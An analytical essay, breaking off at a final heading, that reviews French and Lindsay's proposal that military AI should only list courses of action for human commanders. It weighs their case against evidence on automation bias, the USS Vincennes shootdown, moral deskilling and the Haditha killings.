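# French and Lindsay's proposal that military AI should offer options and leave decisions to humans

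## The chapter and the case for machine decisions that it answers

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons and, increasingly, in the planning and command work that precedes their use. Planning and command software is usually a decision-support system, which gives information, predictions or recommendations to a human who formally makes the decision. Commanders want such software because they have a lot to take in and little time. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) write in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that demand is greatest at the operational level of war, where staffs plan whole campaigns. Traditionally, a staff develops several possible plans, called courses of action, and the commander picks one.

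French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, argue that AI may help to produce courses of action but should never choose one, or give a human only one to choose. They call a system that keeps within these limits an option generator, and they describe this as the "most ethical and valuable role" for AI in military decisions. They give four reasons. People tend to trust an automated system more than its reliability warrants (automation bias). Soldiers who no longer make ethical decisions may lose the ability to make them well (moral deskilling). An army that rushes to hand decisions to AI may become weaker as a result. And when a machine's decision kills the wrong people, it can be hard to find a person who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

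### The authors and the volume

Shannon E. French is a philosopher who has spent much of her career teaching officers. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Shannon French*, she taught at the US Naval Academy for eleven years before joining the university in 2008, and she designed and directs the first American master's programme in military ethics. Her book *The Code of the Warrior* (2003; third edition 2025) examines the values of warrior cultures, and the chapter shares its interest in character. French's *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) also lists nine workshops in 2019 and 2020 on the legal, moral and ethical side of Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Her co-author, Lisa N. Lindsay, is a different person from Jon R. Lindsay of Georgia Tech, who argued in a 2022 article with Avi Goldfarb that AI makes humans more important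 in war.

The chapter is the fifth in Koch and Schoonhoven's *Emerging Military Technologies* (2022), which collects papers from an annual conference of the European chapter of the International Society for Military Ethics (EuroISME). The conference was almost certainly the one in Toledo in May 2018. The volume includes Marcelino Oreja Aguirre's inaugural address from Toledo, which EuroISME (2018) had promised to print in the conference volume. The draft programme, EuroISME's *The Ethical Implications of Emerging Military Technologies* (2018), also lists a talk by French, "Code of the Robot: military virtues and artificial intelligence".

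The argument is older than the chapter's publication date suggests. French and Lindsay last opened their web sources in May 2020, and the newest dated item in their reference list is a news story from July 2018. Armed forces were not yet using large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. The chapter discusses AI systems such as a beauty-contest algorithm, a short-lived Twitter chatbot and IBM's Watson. Its age makes little difference to most of the argument, but a good deal to the strategic part.

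### Deciding, recommending and listing

Suppose a supply convoy has to reach an outpost that is running short of water. A machine that decides sends the trucks down the valley road while the officer in charge watches. A machine that recommends displays "take the valley road" and waits for the officer to approve. A machine that lists options gives the officer three to choose from. The valley road takes two hours, but someone ambushed a truck there last week. The ridge road takes five hours and has been quiet. The convoy could also wait until morning for an escort.

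A human formally decides in the last two cases, so a policy that requires only a human "in the loop" would allow both. French and Lindsay accept only the list. "The moment ai offers just one option, it becomes the voice of authority", they write, and the officer's approval turns into a formality. They therefore disagree both with people who want machines to decide and with people who think a human signature at the end is enough. The chapter opens with the arguments for letting machines decide.

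### Frightened soldiers and calm robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues from how badly people behave in war. He made the argument in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, which French and Lindsay cite, and condensed it in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). His main evidence is a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as calmer ones to have mistreated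 someone. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people, even with training, to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of the battlefield.

He then gives six reasons why robots might do better:

- A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target.
- It may carry better sensors than human eyes and ears.
- It feels no anger or fear.
- It need not bend new information to fit what it already expects, as people under stress do.
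- It can combine more information, faster, before it uses force.
- It can watch the humans beside it and report violations, which might deter some of them.

Arkin argues that a robot would save civilian lives if it broke the laws of war less often than soldiers do. He considers this enough to justify using it, even if it were imperfect.

French and Lindsay report mainly the part about rage and fear, which makes Arkin's position look less substantial than it is. They also make it look bolder. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin writes that machines could reach this standard "but not soon and not easily". He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, wants robots used only alongside soldiers in narrow situations, and says that a human must always bear responsibility for their use. This position is much closer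 to French and Lindsay's than their chapter suggests.

The second half of Arkin's argument, that a robot would fail less often than soldiers do, is the weak part. The survey shows that soldiers fail, but there was no robot to compare them with. Arkin's own prototype had run only in simulation, and according to Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a synopsis of the book, his design work starts from the hypothetical assumption that all the other necessary technologies already exist. Most of the problem is telling civilians from fighters, and that ability is among the technologies he assumes.

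The chapter never disputes the survey. French and Lindsay share much of Arkin's diagnosis, since they want AI to steady troops whose judgment is failing under stress. French gives a more direct answer in *War and Technology*, another chapter from the same year, which tells of Michael Campbell, a US Marine colonel in Somalia in 1992 who had orders to destroy three enemy tanks. The turrets swung toward his unit and his subordinates begged to fire first, but he refused. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. French asks how much harder it would have been to hesitate if an AI system had firmly labelled the tanks as urgent targets. The story is strong, but Arkin could claim it too, because a robot with no life to protect could also have waited for the hatches to open.

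French's other, deeper objection is that the kinds of errors a machine makes matter as well as the number. A system for sorting battlefield casualties might make fewer mistakes than human medics and still consistently underestimate the survival chances of one sex or race, and she would not deploy it. Here she and Arkin do disagree. A machine that killed fewer civilians than humans do would be enough to make Arkin's case if civilian deaths were the only test, but not if the pattern of errors also counts.

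French and Lindsay also disagree with Arkin about why the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Arkin attributes the error partly to human psychology, because the crew saw what it expected to see, so on his reading more automation might have prevented the deaths. French and Lindsay argue that automation helped cause them because the crew trusted its computer.

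### Speed and data

Other advocates of machine decisions care more about tempo than ethics. They usually cite John Boyd, a US Air Force officer who described combat as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act (OODA). A pilot who gets through the loop faster than an opponent changes the situation before the opponent has finished reacting to the last one, so the opponent keeps acting too late. Replacing the human in the "decide" step with a computer shortens the loop. *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues more generally that AI is becoming faster and more accurate than people at military tasks and can consider more information, which may speed up operations and give the side that has it a significant advantage.

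French and Lindsay respond to this argument with Boyd's critics, citing a 2005 article by Jim Storr in the *RUSI Journal*. The critics say the loop fits a few tactical settings, such as a dogfight, but transfers poorly to fighting in a city, where people at many levels of command make decisions at the same time and a bad decision made quickly is not always better than a later one. This criticism is sound, but it limits the speed argument without refuting it, because some engagements are very short. Arkin mentions the Phalanx, a US Navy gun system that can search for, track and engage targets by itself. An officer reading through a list of options would be of little use there. French and Lindsay say that AI should never decide, but they do not discuss such a case.

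Speed is also now an argument for machines that offer options, not just for machines that decide. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, lists a faster tempo as one advantage of software that generates several courses of action for a human staff.

French and Lindsay treat the argument from data as the most serious of the three. It holds that even where speed is not decisive, a computer can weigh more facts, and more sides of a problem, than a human mind can hold at once. They accept this, but argue that the same capacity that might qualify a machine to decide also qualifies it to find options that a tired staff would miss. Whether more data leads to better decisions in war is a separate question. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, criticises the "technocratic confidence" that war is an optimization problem that faster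 processing and better data can solve. Filler thinks this confidence, like fear of runaway machines, distracts from more immediate dangers.

### The arms race

The wish to decide faster comes with a wish to buy faster. China and Russia are investing heavily in military AI, the reasoning goes, so NATO countries must field it first or fall behind. French and Lindsay quote a June 2018 memo in which Patrick Shanahan, then US deputy secretary of defense, told his department to make rapid AI adoption a reality, though they add, fairly, that the same memo asked for a strong commitment to ethics and safety. Their reply makes four points:

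1. Early adopters of a military technology do not always gain an advantage from it, or keep one.
2. Better technology does not assure victory in an asymmetric conflict, one between a strong side and a much weaker one.
3. Every new technology brings new ways to fail.
4. A country that takes its time can harden its own systems and look for the flaws in its opponents'.

French and Lindsay's historical examples on the first point are evenly divided. Against early adoption, they cite gunpowder, which China invented in the 9th century but which they say nobody used really effectively until Egyptian troops did in the 13th. They also cite the failed submarine of the American Revolution, Germany's jet fighters in the Second World War, and the Soviet Union's many technical firsts. In favour, they cite the English longbow at Agincourt, the tank, radar and the atomic bomb. They rightly call the record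 mixed, but they give no rule for choosing these eight cases, and several don't test the effect of adopting early. The longbow was already an old weapon by Agincourt, and Germany lost the war for many reasons besides its jets, as they acknowledge. A few counterexamples are enough to show that moving first doesn't guarantee an advantage. But a defence ministry wants to know how likely an advantage is and how much harm adopting late would do, and eight hand-picked cases are not enough to estimate either. The atomic bomb is the most awkward example for their argument, because people who fear an AI race fear a lead of that sort.

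The second point has a similar gap. The Gauls beat the Romans (who later conquered Gaul), the American colonists beat Britain (with the French fleet's help), and the United States could not win in Vietnam. But French and Lindsay concede that new technology can be essential "in more evenly matched conflicts", and their opponents have that kind of conflict in mind, since the race in question is between great powers.

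The third point is the strongest. Elsewhere in the chapter, French and Lindsay recall that American troops' M-16 rifles jammed in Vietnam, and they name the Bradley fighting vehicle and the Osprey aircraft as flawed systems that the US military rushed into use. They conclude from this that a country should research military AI intensively, build countermeasures against it, and wait to field it until it can do so well. That is sensible if latecomers can catch up and if research finds the flaws that matter, though some flaws appear only in use.

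### Predictable, hackable and outwitted

The chapter adds that automated systems, unlike human troops, are predictable and can be hacked, whereas nobody can turn a platoon against its own side by changing a few lines of code. The claim about hacking has held up. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) says that biased, incomplete or adversarial data can distort an AI system's decisions "in unpredictable ways", although this is in tension with the claim that such systems are predictable. French's own *War and Technology* describes how MIT students altered images and objects so that Google's image-recognition software took a cat for a bowl of guacamole and a turtle for a rifle, and French concludes that machine errors may be harder to guard against than familiar human ones. The two views may be compatible, since an attacker who has studied a system can trigger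 the same mistake repeatedly while the people who rely on it do not see the mistake coming. The weakness remains when the machine only lists options, because an enemy who can corrupt a target list can also corrupt a list of courses of action.

French and Lindsay's boldest claim is that talented human strategists will prevail over machines. They argue that AI wins at chess and Go because those games have fixed rules, whereas war has no fixed rules and people in extreme danger do surprising things that work. In their view, a general with Clausewitz's *coup d'oeil*, the ability to take in a situation at a glance, will keep the advantage until AI is as flexible as the human mind, which they think advances in quantum computing might bring about. In *War and Technology*, French also writes that the field is "nowhere near" human-like general intelligence, and that salespeople promise things AI will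 not do for decades, if ever.

This view was common around 2020, and it has aged badly. By late 2026, without quantum computing, the leading AI models have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This does not prove that a machine could command an army, since a proof can be checked and mathematics involves no enemy trying to deceive you. But an army can no longer assume that its human strategists will be cleverer than machines, and a rule against machine decisions that rested on that assumption would be getting weaker every year. French and Lindsay's worry about automation bias does not depend on that assumption, because the better a machine's advice usually is, the less reason a busy officer has to check it.

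## How advice from a machine can become the decision

When a warning panel indicates a fire in the left engine, the pilot also has several gauges that can help show whether there is one. Without the panel, the pilot would have to read them all and work out what they mean together. With the panel, the pilot has an answer before starting to look, and so looks at less. If nothing the pilot happens to notice contradicts the warning, the pilot shuts down the engine, and the warning has determined a decision that was formally the pilot's.

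French and Lindsay open their chapter with automation bias because it can lead people to unintentionally hand decisions to a machine.

The errors come in two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid didn't report it, as when a pilot overlooks a fire because the panel stayed dark. A commission error is following an automated instruction that other available evidence contradicts, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine on the panel's instruction although the gauges read normal.

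### Eighty students and a fallible aid

The chapter relies mainly on an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick described in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, gives a fuller account of the same experiment in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a news report on the 1999 paper, describes the same 80 students, half of them with an automated aid, and gives error rates that match those in the NASA report.

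The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target on a computer screen. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Each student faced 100 of these events over eight runs of just over eight minutes each. Half of the students also had an aid, which showed messages in a corner of the screen announcing events and recommending what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but said that all their other instruments were always right. They could check the aid by glancing at another part of the same screen.

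The aid announced 94 of the 100 events and stayed silent on six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, so they caught about 59%. Students without it missed 0.18 and caught 97%. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the aided students obeyed it 3.92 times on average. Almost a quarter of them obeyed it all six times. (Skitka's report at one point puts the aided students' accuracy on the silent events at 65%, which doesn't fit its own average. The same students followed 65% of the false instructions, so the figure may have strayed from there.)

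The 97% is probably a little high, because Skitka counted any response to a silent event as noticing it, even a press of the wrong button. On ordinary events, where only the right button counted, the unaided students scored about 82%. The same lenient rule applied to both groups, though, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

French and Lindsay report the 59% and the 97% correctly, but they leave out that the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the students without it. Skitka's averages imply that the aid gained them about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost them about six on the twelve where it failed. The abstract of the 1999 paper says that the unaided participants outperformed the aided ones, which is true of the events where the aid failed but not of the whole session.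 Whether the overall gain justifies using such an aid depends on how serious each error is. The simulator counted every event equally, but errors in a war can differ greatly in the harm they do, and one of the aid's failures might involve an airliner.

### Too much trust, or too little checking

The chapter also leaves out the students' opinion of the aid, which complicates French and Lindsay's explanation that people make these errors because they trust computers too much. The aided students underestimated their aid. They guessed on average that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, and they all remembered that the gauges were accurate. They therefore had no reason to trust the aid over the gauges, and it is more likely that many of them never looked at the gauges.

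Students in Skitka's study also made more errors of both omission and commission if they said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task, and the link was stronger for commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). Trust still played some part, since students who believed that the aid made them more accurate erred more, and those who thought it often gave wrong instructions erred less. (These findings come from Skitka's table of correlations; the accompanying text draws the opposite conclusion about reliability.) Aviation Today likens the effect to social loafing, the tendency of people to work less hard in a group than alone. People treat the computer as a teammate and leave some of the monitoring to it.

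In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether reminding people to check an automated aid would reduce their errors. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some were trained that they must verify the aid's instructions, and some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither measure reduced errors, and neither did a second crew member. Students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, made 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training, but they made as many omission errors as everyone else. These results are discouraging for any army that plans to solve the problem by adding a second operator or a warning label.

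Professional pilots have made the same mistakes as the students tested in a cubicle. French and Lindsay cite a small NASA simulator study from 1992 by Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani. Crews using an automatic checklist were prompted to shut down engine 1, although the engine readings showed worse damage to engine 2. Three-quarters of these crews shut down engine 1, compared with a quarter of those using a paper checklist. The crews with the automatic checklist also discussed much less information beforehand. In another simulator study, described by Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

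Later research suggests that whether people catch a machine's mistakes depends heavily on effort and motive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work, or when they already liked AI. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's crowdwork site, who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. A targeting officer's expertise and large stake in being right should help, but the officer may have no more time than a crowdworker.

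Skitka planted the aid's errors, but a real system's errors can follow a pattern. French and Lindsay point out that human prejudice enters through the training data. An algorithm that judged a beauty contest in 2016, for example, strongly favoured lighter-skinned contestants because its developers had trained it on too few photographs of anyone else. A user who doesn't check the output passes the prejudice on, and may think the output objective because it came from a computer.

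### The USS Vincennes

French and Lindsay's gravest example is the Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner. They write that the ship's Aegis radar system misidentified the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and that nobody in the command crew of eighteen disagreed with the computer. The Navy officers who investigated concluded almost the opposite.

A crew member identified the airliner as an F-14. Aegis did not identify types of aircraft. In his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that this was "still a matter for human judgment" and that the system's sensor data were accurate. The crew member selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared, and his equipment stayed set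 to receive transponder signals from the airfield while the airliner flew on. He picked up a military code that Iranian F-14s used, probably from a plane on the ground, and announced an F-14. The ship's computer never linked that code to the airliner.

Another crew member then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on the console in front of him and did not look. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", he told the investigators. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. The captain, William Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him and carried on.

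Rogers's ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and he had only about seven minutes between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Navy medical experts thought that the crew member who reported the descent had unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit the attack he expected, and Ronald Arkin reads the case in a similar way. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone.

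The computer may still have played a part in the false reports of a descent. In *The Fog of War*, the Navy historian Samuel Cox (2018) explains that Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. A nearby American ship, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft as 4131, and the Aegis computer switched to that number. It then reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending toward its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, meaning the airliner, his crew told him that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

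The US Department of Defense report records the change of number but rules out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between the ships. It suggests instead that the crew member misread his display or that others took his range figures for altitudes. But the report's own log partly supports Cox. In the last few minutes before the launch, someone at a console on Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds, when that track was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. Vincennes later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, though it was really about 385.

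So the Vincennes is a poor example of a crew deferring to a computer's judgment. It is also a poor example of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's output even when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. Aegis had accurate data on the aircraft's height, speed and transponder code, but it did not identify the aircraft as a civilian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, nevertheless use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis made the correct identification and the crew rejected it.

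Part of the example still supports French and Lindsay's concern. After the first crew member called out an F-14, another attached that label to the aircraft on the large screen that the commanders watched. This put a human guess among the radar data, on a screen that could not show live altitude, the one figure that might have raised doubts. On USS Sides, Commander David Carlson correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. According to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed that the Aegis radar on Vincennes gave a better picture than his own. That is much closer to what French and Lindsay fear, though it happened on Sides rather than Vincennes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organizations, and all three went wrong here.

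The chapter's other military case fits its argument better. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft that the Patriot system had misclassified as Iraqi rockets. The soldiers in charge had a veto but didn't use it. French and Lindsay say the soldiers were unwilling to overrule what they saw as the computer's quicker and better judgment. The only source they cite for this is Peter Singer's book *Wired for War*, not an official inquiry. This is weak evidence for a claim about motives, since an observer would have trouble telling a soldier who defers to a machine from one who runs out of time.

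### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took a survey in which they told friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries, also young and university-educated, who had done the same task in 2022.

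After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some of the features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the survey described in either case as extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was sometimes wrong, and participants could keep their first answer or change it.

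Cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as civilians. (Kahn and colleagues give the rates as 6.5% and 11.6% in their text, but as 14% and 23% in their summary tables.) Cadets switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it had not (4.6%), while civilians switched about as often in either case. Cadets switched almost as often on a human's advice (6.1%) as on an AI's (6.5%), which counts against French and Lindsay's claim that troops are likely to trust an AI's judgment over that of their human peers.

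Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%. These rates include many trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, they used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

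Both groups failed to follow correct advice much more often, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and conclude that people discount good advice more readily than they accept bad advice. The figures probably overstate the aversion. The number of trials is about the same as the number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests the count included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

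The gap in automation bias is harder to dismiss, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain it, but say they cannot prove this. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained when the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in their experience of AI, and the civilians took the survey three years earlier.

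For French and Lindsay's purposes, the study's largest limit is that participants examined the aircraft and committed to an answer before any advice appeared. The advice therefore could not cut their search short. It also could not cause omission errors, because participants had no chance to miss something that the AI had not mentioned. In Skitka's simulator, the aid's message could arrive before the student had checked anything, as it would for an officer who opens a screen and finds a recommendation already there.

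## How the option generator would work and what it should protect

French and Lindsay would instead give that officer a list of options, to keep the officer practised at ethical decisions and ensure that a person is accountable for the result.

### Moral skill needs practice

Aristotle taught that people acquire virtues much as they acquire crafts, by practice. People become honest by telling the truth many times, at first by copying an honest person and later by judging for themselves when and how to tell it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) applied this to armies in *The Future of Military Virtue*, arguing that soldiers who no longer decide when force is justified will lose the skill of doing so. Vallor calls this moral deskilling, and thinks it would be a loss even if machines made the decisions better than any soldier and killed fewer civilians.

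Putting a human in charge of the machine does not solve the problem, because supervising does not teach the skill it requires. Vallor argues that only a person who has made many decisions of the same kind can tell when to overrule one. Approving or vetoing a decision takes less skill than making one, especially for someone who has a fraction of a second to respond or dozens of drones to watch.

French and Lindsay adopt this argument and add that soldiers who mostly watch a machine decide will feel less confident when they ought to challenge it. These soldiers also cannot learn from the machine, because AI systems rarely reveal the reasons for their decisions. In *War and Technology*, French gives an example of how odd those reasons can be. Researchers trained software to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. Many graduate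 students who had studied machine learning trusted the software until the researchers explained how it worked. French and Lindsay think the worst loss is to the soldiers themselves, because good character lasts for life and an army that denies them practice in making decisions takes it away.

French and Lindsay compare moral judgment to celestial navigation, which is finding a ship's position from the stars. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation as a requirement in the age of GPS, then restored it after hearing from the fleet. Officers need the skill if an enemy jams the satellites, and also to notice when GPS is wrong. Similarly, a soldier out of practice at weighing right and wrong may not notice that a faulty system is drifting toward an unlawful attack. The analogy is good but imperfect, because a moral judgment can't eventually be checked the way a ship's position can.

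None of this measures moral deskilling in actual soldiers. Vallor says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question and depends on how they use it. She adds in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014) that technology could also raise moral skill. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that martial virtues still matter in modern war, and cite the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine. This is some evidence that technology does not by itself remove the moral content of a soldier's work, but drone pilots still make decisions, which is the practice Vallor wants to keep.

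### Who answers for the dead

French and Lindsay imagine a targeting system that supposedly follows the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a military's orders on when and how its members may use force). The system offers the troops only one target, they attack it, and innocent people die. Investigators could blame the manufacturer, the programmers or the technician on the ground, and perhaps nobody would be held responsible for the deaths.

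French and Lindsay call this a "moral vacuum", a term they borrow from the political theorist Elke Schwarz. In *Technology and moral vacuums in just war theorising* (2018), Schwarz argues that technology sets the limits within which people deliberate about killing, and that this leads them to defer to it too much. A moral vacuum exists when a technical process has determined that some harm is permissible and nobody is responsible for that judgment. French quotes at length a passage that uses the example of a signature strike, an attack on someone whose pattern of daily life an algorithm has matched to a terrorist's. Nobody can easily check whether the match was right. Schwarz is even more pessimistic in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), writing that ethics has "taken a leave of absence" from armed forces for which AI is becoming basic infrastructure.

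Filler thinks much of this anxiety is misplaced because long-range artillery, strategic bombing and precision weapons had already put distance between the people who use force and the people who suffer it, and AI continues the trend. That is true of distance, but a howitzer doesn't select targets, and the vacuum that Schwarz describes comes from the machine's part in choosing whom to kill.

One response would be to hold the machine responsible. A 2008 report for the US Navy by Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney raised the possibility of treating autonomous robots as "quasi-agents" with diminished responsibility, a category that includes children. French and Lindsay see no benefit in this, because punishing a robot would make nobody safer, while finding and correcting the cause of its error would. They argue that if AI never makes decisions, the question of its guilt does not arise,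 and the humans in charge remain culpable and have good reason to watch it closely.

Leaving the choice to a human does more to ensure that someone can be blamed than to ensure that the blame is fair. Suppose the system lists three ways to attack a house, and all three rest on the same false report that fighters are inside. The officer who picks one has made a decision, but may have had no way to discover the error. The programmers and the people who supplied the data contributed to the deaths just as they would have if the system had offered only one option. Full accountability would also require that the officer could check the information behind the options, and French and Lindsay say little about how.

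### From sensor data to a list

French and Lindsay give no technical design, but they describe the system's job in enough detail to apply it to the convoy example. The software would take in sensor data and reports, such as those on last week's ambush in the valley and the outpost's remaining water. It would also hold the relevant law, the current rules of engagement, and the force's tactical, operational and strategic objectives. Here the tactical aim is to deliver water, while the wider campaign might depend on keeping the valley's villagers friendly. Somebody would have to program a balance between such aims, a hard problem that they mention in a single sentence.

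Under French and Lindsay's proposal, the software would then flag logical fallacies, challenge assumptions and expose blind spots in the officer's thinking. If the officer assumes that the water must arrive tonight, it might point out that the outpost can last until noon tomorrow. Next, it would list the options, which are the valley road, the ridge road and waiting for an escort, and if time allowed, it would give the advantages and drawbacks of each.

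The officer would interpret the law, choose an option, and remain free to reject one that is legal but wrong. French and Lindsay attribute the sense that something "just isn't right" to experience and well-practised virtue. The officer's role thus depends on the same moral skill that the system is meant to protect.

French and Lindsay compare the software to a military chaplain, whose duties in the US Navy include advising the commander on ethics, and note that there are too few chaplains. They would also use the software outside combat, and mention the Navy's "Fat Leonard" corruption scandal. That example is doubtful, because officers who take bribes usually already know that bribery is wrong.

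French and Lindsay's one firm rule is that the software must never offer only one course of action. They expect that having several options will counter three effects of combat stress. Someone caught in a false dilemma, who sees only "shoot or die", may find another way out on the list. Someone with tunnel vision may solve the immediate problem and create a larger one, so the options should take the wider objectives into account. If someone is overloaded with information, the software would sort it first. French's later chapter gives some support for the rule by citing M. L. Cummings's summary of a study of airline pilots. When a planning tool gave the pilots one flight plan, 40% reasoned less about an uncertain situation, or not at all, although they could explore alternatives.

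But the rule sets only the number of options, so a list with one sensible plan and two hopeless ones would satisfy it and still leave the officer with one real choice. French and Lindsay do ask for "multiple viable options", but a situation may not provide them. If holding fire is the only lawful course, the software must break the rule, pad the list with something unlawful, or divide holding fire into variants such as taking cover, pulling back and calling for help. The variants could be useful, but designers would have to plan for them. A longer list also gives the officer more to read, which doesn't help with overload.

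### One minute in Haditha

In French and Lindsay's main combat example, a marine had almost no time to read anything before he acted. On 19 November 2005, a bomb hit a convoy of US Marines and Iraqi soldiers in Haditha, Iraq, killing one marine and seriously wounding another. Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown, described what happened next in a talk at the University of Oxford (2019). Sergeant Frank Wuterich, who was leading the convoy on his first combat deployment, pulled over. About 30 seconds after the blast, he saw five young men standing by a car about ten metres away. They were unarmed and did nothing hostile. He knelt and shot them, less than a minute after the explosion. The men were four students and the driver they had hired to take them to class. In all, the marines killed 24 unarmed civilians.

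Regan and the Navy psychologist Kevin Mullaney analysed that minute in a 2018 conference talk, which French and Lindsay cite, and in the article *One Minute in Haditha* (2019). The marines missed clues, including that the car rode too high to be full of weapons. French and Lindsay imagine a system that scans the scene and reports: "Apparent civilian car detected. Not carrying a heavy load." They consider this neutral because it does not determine what anyone should do. A second message, which they think might be even more valuable, would report likely civilians and no incoming fire, and remind the marines that "current rules of engagement prohibit firing unless fired upon".

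Neither message contains any options, so the chapter's fullest example of an option generator is actually a system of alerts. A list of options might have suited the case, if anyone could have read it in time. Wuterich later said that "engaging was the only choice", but this was a false dilemma, because he could have taken cover and kept the men in view.

The real rules were also more complicated than the imagined one. According to Regan, marines needed "reasonable certainty" that they were firing at a legitimate military target, and they could fire at anyone who showed hostile behaviour or hostile intent. French and Lindsay do not claim to quote the actual rules, but their simplification makes the machine's task much easier, because software can detect gunfire far more readily than intent. French herself stresses the difficulty of detecting intent in *War and Technology*, where she cites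 the psychologist Phil Rubin's testimony to Congress that the supposed science of spotting hostile airline passengers from their fleeting expressions was "snake oil". An accurate reminder would have been that Wuterich needed reasonable certainty, and he may well have believed that he had it.

Regan's explanation raises a further difficulty, because he thinks Wuterich lacked the right emotion as well as reasoning. A strong aversion to killing civilians, he suggests, might have held back Wuterich's anger and fear. Regan contrasts him with Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who was furious when he intervened to stop the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. The theory draws on research into people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that processes emotion. They can still reason abstractly, but they make terrible practical decisions because no feeling steers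 them away from bad outcomes. Regan admits that applying this to moral decisions is speculative.

If he is right, a calm message would have reminded Wuterich of a rule he already knew without giving him the feeling that makes people act on it. It might still have helped by slowing him down, since Regan thinks that looking for another minute or less could have saved the five men. The same theory gives firmer support to Vallor's concern about practice, because under it people develop such feelings through experience and by reflecting on how their actions affected others.

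### What Milgram's dissenters did

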